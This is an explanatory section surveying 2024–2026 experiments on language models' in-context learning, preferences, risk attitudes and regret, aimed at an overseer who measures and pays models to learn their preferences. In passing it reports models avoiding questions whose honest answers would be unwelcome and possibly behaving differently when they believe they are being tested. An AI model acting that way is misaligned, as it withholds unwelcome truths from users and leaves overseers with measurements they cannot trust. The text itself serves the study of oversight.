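A large language model is easier to restart than a system that changes a little after every interaction. Developers usually keep a deployed model's weights fixed until the next version, so until then it can learn only from the text it receives. Starting a new conversation without stored notes therefore separates contexts cleanly, as Yorulmaz and Başar had to assume. The overseer can also replay a conversation many times to estimate the probability of each choice. The other premises, such as constant preferences, small regret and payments of known worth, need experimental evidence.

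### What adapts

Within a conversation, a model adapts to the history of choices and results in its context. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) tested this with a task in which the correct answers reversed without warning. On the first trial after a reversal, accuracy fell to almost zero. In some sessions, it recovered to about 80% on the next trial, after a single error, compared with over 90% for people. In other sessions, the models adjusted gradually. A mean-based learner couldn't recover after one error, because its totals would still favour the old answers. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model follows one learning rule, even within a single task.

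Stored memory can change the learning rule too. In *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 made repeated yes-or-no predictions with advice from four experts. With only the history as input, its regret was close to that of simple rules such as following the previous winner. When it could also write itself a short note after each round, it tracked how often each expert had been right, and its regret fell significantly. An operator who switches on a memory feature may therefore also have to replace the regret budget.

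A model's weights change when its developer releases a new version or trains the current one further. This can change what the model prefers and how well it learns, so an overseer who restarts after an update has to check both again.

### Preferences between tasks

In many studies, researchers ask models which of two outcomes they would prefer but give them neither. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead required twenty models from ten developers to start on whichever task they picked. In one experiment, each model chose one question from each of 900 pairs, with most of the questions taken from the website Quora. In another, it chose one professional task from each of 720 pairs, taken from a collection called GDPval. The researchers cut off the answers to the professional tasks after 300 tokens (word fragments), but didn't tell the models this before they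 chose.

The preferences were often strong. Given a choice between its favourite and least favourite categories of question, a model would typically pick the favourite 97% of the time. Nearly every model's favourite category was "leisure", a set of questions the researchers wrote to elicit the kind of text models produce when they can write about anything. Models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. They also chose the shorter of two assignments more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative.

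The models also agreed somewhat with one another. The table gives the median rank correlation between pairs of models, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| What the models ranked | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 categories of question | 0.79 |
| 200 individual questions | 0.63 |
| 9 industry sectors | 0.53 |
| 180 individual professional tasks | 0.46 |

Agreement doesn't show that each model is consistent, so the researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. No set of fixed utilities can explain a cycle unless some of the choices are mistakes or ties. The share of triplets of options that formed a cycle tended to be lower in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67.

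The order of the options may explain some of this trend. Llama 3.3 70B, the most extreme case, would pick the first of two equally attractive professional tasks with odds of 257 to 1. The order was random, so a model that always picked the first option would produce cycles in a quarter of all triplets, as many as a model that chose at random. When Wang, Lobanova and colleagues left out the models with a strong position bias, the correlation for questions weakened only to −0.60. For professional tasks it was −0.25, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with 13 models. They argue that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. An overseer should still separate the causes, because showing each pair in both orders cancels a position bias but doesn't remove a cycle in the model's preferences.

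These scores come from the Bradley–Terry model (Boltzmann choice between two options) with an added term for position. Like any Boltzmann estimate, they can't separate how strongly a language model prefers leisure from how consistently it chooses. Each prompt contained a single pair of options and no record of earlier choices, so the experiment measures the preferences a language model starts with rather than what it learns to choose.

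### Attitudes to risk

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, put numbers on one kind of preference. They asked twelve models to choose between investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. For the seven models with public weights, the researchers could read the exact probability of each letter. For the other five, they repeated each question many times. They then fitted the utility function

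$$V = \mu - \beta\,(\sigma^2+\mu^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the return and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, both in percent. Here $\beta$ measures aversion to risk, not the consistency of choice as in the Boltzmann formula.

All twelve models were risk-averse, with $\beta$ between 0.003 and 0.011. This range is wide enough to affect decisions. Suppose a safe investment returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. A chooser prefers the risky one if $\beta$ is below 5/875, or about 0.0057. By these estimates, eight of the models would choose the risky investment and four, including GPT-4o, would choose the safe one.

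The models did well on tests of ranking. All of them favoured an investment with a higher return and a lower risk, and their choices were nearly always transitive, although Claude 4.5 Haiku failed in about 14% of the cases tested. They did much worse on two tests of invariance:

- *Identical options.* The researchers offered the same investment twice, under the labels A and B. A score of 1 means that the model splits its choices evenly, and 0 means that it always picks the same label.
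- *An irrelevant third option.* They added an investment that was worse than both of the others. A score of 1 means that the odds between the original two didn't change, and a score of 0.5 means that they changed by a factor of three.

The last two rows of the table show versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Buchanan and Foster trained to have a particular attitude to risk.

| Model | Identical options | Third option | Transitivity | Risk aversion β |
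|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 | 1.000 | 0.007 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.857 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.968 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.994 | 0.009 |
| Llama, trained towards β = 0.0001 | 0.994 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 0.000087 |
| Llama, trained towards β = 0.0045 | 0.987 | 0.800 | 0.958 | 0.00456 |

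Nine of the twelve original models scored below 0.1 when the options were identical, meaning they chose one label more than 95% of the time on average. Buchanan and Foster point out that the models lose nothing by this, since the investments are the same. It therefore adds no regret, and even a regret budget of zero allows it. But an overseer who applied the Boltzmann formula to GPT-4o's choices would infer a large difference in utility between two identical investments.

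The third-option test is a problem for the Boltzmann formula itself, which implies that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. It also complicates the earlier suggestion to add an idle option to the operator's job queues. If the model's apparent preference between A and B changes when it can idle, the operator has two estimates of the gap between them and no clear reason to trust either.

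The training result shows that a developer can set the preference an overseer measures. Buchanan and Foster adjusted the model's weights until its choice probabilities matched those of a chosen utility function, then tested it on new pairs of investments. The estimates were close to the targets, although each target fell just outside the estimate's 95% confidence interval. In the example above, the estimates imply that the original Llama would pick the risky investment about 47% of the time. The version trained towards near-neutrality would pick it 99% of the time, and the other trained version 67%.

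An overseer's measurement of a model's attitude to risk therefore applies to the model's current weights, and modest further training could make it outdated. The experiment covers only quick choices between investments, so it doesn't show whether the new attitude would carry over to other decisions or persist when the model reasons for longer.

### Early evidence on regret

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to measure the regret of language models. In each round, GPT-4 and several other models received every option's loss from all previous rounds and output a probability of choosing each option. The prompts didn't tell the models to minimise regret or explain how to use the history. In most of the tests, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard no-regret algorithms.

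GPT-4o's regret still grew fairly fast in the longest runs, which lasted 500 rounds. In these runs, the model received only the running total for each option, because sending the full history would have been too expensive. With random costs, its regret grew roughly in proportion to $T^{0.85}$, compared with $T^{0.60}$ for a tuned version of exponential weights.

GPT-4 did poorly on two kinds of loss sequence. In one, the losses alternated with added noise, which made the better option hard to identify. In the other, the researchers waited for the model to state its probabilities, then assigned a loss of 10 to the option it favoured and 0 to the other. A model that puts all its probability on one option each round loses 10 every time, while choosing the better fixed option in every round would lose at most 5 per round on average. Park and colleagues couldn't rule out, for either kind of sequence,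 that GPT-4's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. A no-regret rule has to work for every sequence, so success in the other tests doesn't establish that GPT-4 followed one.

GPT-4's regret also depended on the form of the history it saw. On one regular sequence, its regret was negative when it saw every past loss, because it recognised the pattern. When it saw only the totals, its regret was much higher than that of the standard algorithms. The DeepSeek-V3 result doesn't conflict with this, because that model kept the full history and wrote its own notes.

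### Small regret without much learning

A model can also have small regret because it starts with the right choice. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 look for gold coins by choosing between two planets, X and Y. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the models were shown only the results of their own choices.

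When choosing planet X succeeded 75% of the time and choosing planet Y succeeded 25% of the time, each model's best average was between 72 and 75 successes, close to the 75 expected from always choosing X. But the models almost always started with X anyway and rarely tried Y, so their low regret in this test doesn't show how well they would have done if Y had been better.

When both planets paid off 25% of the time, the models still settled on one of them. With the least random settings, each model chose the same planet in 80 or more of the 100 rounds in at least 90% of its runs. People in an earlier experiment split their choices about evenly. The models' choices came from the order of the options and early luck, but an observer who saw only the choices could easily mistake them for a preference.

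Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted a learning rule to these choices that combines Boltzmann choice with a running estimate of each planet's value. The fit suggests that the language models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, but the estimated consistency of choice was at 5, the upper limit they had set. They say that richer learning rules could show whether this reflects the language models' true behaviour or a mistake in the formula.

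The formula seems incomplete. If a success counts as 1, a learner with a consistency of 5 that values one planet at 0.25 and the other at zero would still choose the second about 22% of the time. With the least random settings, however, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after only about 3% of their failures. A tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of the outcome would explain this better than a difference in value, and the researchers list it among the extensions to try.

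### Newer tests of learning

Later models do better on some of these tasks, but the results depend heavily on the kind of decision. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models statistical problems that required them to estimate a probability and then act on it. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made perfect decisions on the simplest problems when they could reason first. Models that were perfect on these had losses on problems with three features and larger losses with five, mainly because their probability estimates were wrong. Weaker models often estimated the probability reasonably well but then chose the wrong action. Regret here is the loss on individual decisions, so zero regret shows good judgment on a given problem but does not show that total regret would stay low over a long series of choices.

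Models have learned less reliably over a series of choices. *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (2025) found that regret didn't fall systematically with experience in any of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to accept each of nine contracts in turn, and saw how the accepted ones turned out. They differed widely in how much they learned from these outcomes.

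*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared language models directly with learning algorithms. Eleven models each played a seller competing with three rule-based sellers for 24 simulated customers. The customers' preferences were hidden, and a seller that lost a sale saw only the winning offer. Between rounds 31 and 40, half of the customers swapped their preferences for two product features without notice. Each game lasted about 79 rounds.

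| Seller | Total profit |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest reasoning effort | $2,976 |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning effort | $2,693 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2,614 |
| Thompson sampling | $1,426 |
| EXP4 | $1,023 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | $266 |

Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. The best models earned about twice as much as Thompson sampling, which did better than six of the eleven models at their standard settings. The best models recovered from the change in preferences within 5 to 15 rounds, while Thompson sampling took about 30.

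Other models recovered poorly. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 improved fastest before the change, but on the affected customers they ended about 19 percentage points below their earlier peak in sales won. Even the models that failed to recover mentioned their losses in their written notes within a few rounds. They then settled on one new explanation and kept making small adjustments to it. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found a similar weakness in a task with changing rules. Most models beat the human participants, but their mistakes usually came from sticking to the old rule.

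The best seller earned only 32% of what it could have earned by making every customer the ideal offer in every round. This benchmark is much stricter than the best fixed option, so the 68% shortfall can't serve as a regret budget. Newer versions didn't always earn more. At standard settings, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 10% of the ideal profit, compared with 30% for Opus 4.6 and 18% for Opus 4.5. All these models were available by August 2026, and an overseer can't assume that their successors learn in the same way.

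A developer might be able to train a model to have low regret. Park and colleagues trained small models on a measure of regret, and these models succeeded on the sequences where GPT-4 had failed. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends this to swap regret, again in a very small model. It also describes existing language models as still struggling with standard tasks of this kind. Training for low regret would give an overseer a better reason to trust a regret budget, but only for payoffs like those used in training.

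### What could count as payment

To use the payment algorithm, an overseer needs something the model values by a known amount. One candidate is an outcome the model ranks highly, such as a donation to a cause. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such outcomes motivate models to work better.

Researchers first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or another. The rankings they fitted to these answers predicted 94% of further choices correctly. Each model then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a fictional competition. They told each model in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the prompts.

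| What the prompt contained | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| A reward the model ranked highly | A reward it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome as the reward | No stated reward | 40.5% |

Promising the models rewards they preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of their work over 8,400 pairs of prompts. The models did better when told to try harder, so they had room to improve. Promises of harmful outcomes made their work worse, so they weren't ignoring the promises. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a consistent ranking of outcomes isn't evidence that the preferred ones work as incentives.

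This doesn't prove that models can't be paid. The models had no reason to believe that the sponsor existed, and the reward depended on winning a competition whose odds they didn't know. An overseer would also use payments to influence which option a model picks, not how well it works, and a donation attached to one of two tasks might affect that choice. However, the overseer can't use a separate ranking to estimate what the donation is worth to the model, because that ranking failed to predict behaviour in this experiment.

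Points or coins in a game are easier to interpret. In the two-planet experiment, the prompt told the models to find as many gold coins as possible, which gave each coin a clear worth within the game. Without that instruction, there is little reason to expect a model to give up anything for coins.

A third possibility is to reward the model with work it likes. An operator could promise that if the model picks queue B, it may answer a "leisure" question afterwards. The model would actually receive this reward, and the results of Wang, Lobanova and colleagues suggest that it would often choose such a question over others. The results don't show whether the reward adds a fixed amount to the utility of a task, as the payment algorithm requires. The operator could partly test this by attaching the same reward to both queues, which shouldn't change the model's choice if the amount is fixed. Choices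 in the investment experiment were sensitive to irrelevant options, which is a reason to run this test first.

Reward during training is a poor guide to what a model will accept as compensation. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues note that developers often reward models for completing tedious tasks, yet the models avoided such tasks when they had a choice.

### Preferences and instructions

The experiments on preferences and the experiments on regret measured different things. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues asked models which task they would prefer, and Buchanan and Foster did not specify an attitude to risk. Neither experiment involved learning from earlier choices. In the experiments on regret, the prompt or the rules of the game set the goal, such as finding coins or earning profit. Low regret in those experiments shows only that a model pursues an assigned goal well, so it is weak support for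 a regret budget based on the model's own preferences.

Most deployed models work under instructions, which can affect their choices more than their preferences do. Suppose a model would prefer queue B to queue A by 0.4 without instructions, but its operator has told it to clear A first. If the model obeys regardless of the bonuses, the bonuses reach their limits and the operator wrongly infers that the model prefers A by at least 2.

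A model that picks queue A because it was told to can be modelled as having a strong preference for obeying. But the overseer has then measured the utility of "queue A when told to pick A", which is little help in predicting what the model would do under a different instruction or none. The overseer can test for this by reversing the instruction. If the choices reverse too, they mainly reflect what the operator said.

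Even without any instructions, a model's choices may not be its own in some deeper sense. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model's behaviour largely follows the character it is playing, and developers train models to play a helpful assistant by default. A model may also choose differently when it believes it is being tested. The overseer then learns its preferences under test and can only assume that they hold in ordinary use.

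### From short experiments to long theorems

None of these experiments tested the theorems in the earlier sections, and most of the theorems' guarantees need far more rounds than the experiments lasted. The longest run described above had 500 rounds, and most had 100 or fewer. For example, the payment algorithm's error bound is 0.11 for 10,000 rounds but 1.1 for 100 rounds, which is more than the largest gap the algorithm is designed to measure.

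Running 100 separate conversations of 100 rounds would average out random variation, but it wouldn't solve this, because the model would have to start learning again in each conversation and the regret per round would be the same. A single conversation of 10,000 rounds is expensive if the model has to reread the full history before every choice, because the total text it reads grows with the square of the number of rounds. It would read about 400 times as much as in a conversation of 500 rounds.

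How fast regret grows matters even more. Halving the regret per round takes four times as many rounds if regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, but about 100 times as many if it grows like $T^{0.85}$, the rate measured for GPT-4o. The factor of 100 assumes that a trend observed over 500 rounds continues, and it comes from one older model that saw only running totals.

The evidence also comes from random costs, whereas the payment algorithm reacts to each choice. Its reactions are a milder version of the test in which Park and colleagues penalised whichever option GPT-4 favoured. Before using the algorithm on a language model, an overseer should therefore measure the model's regret against payments that react in this way, using a goal whose payoffs the overseer knows.
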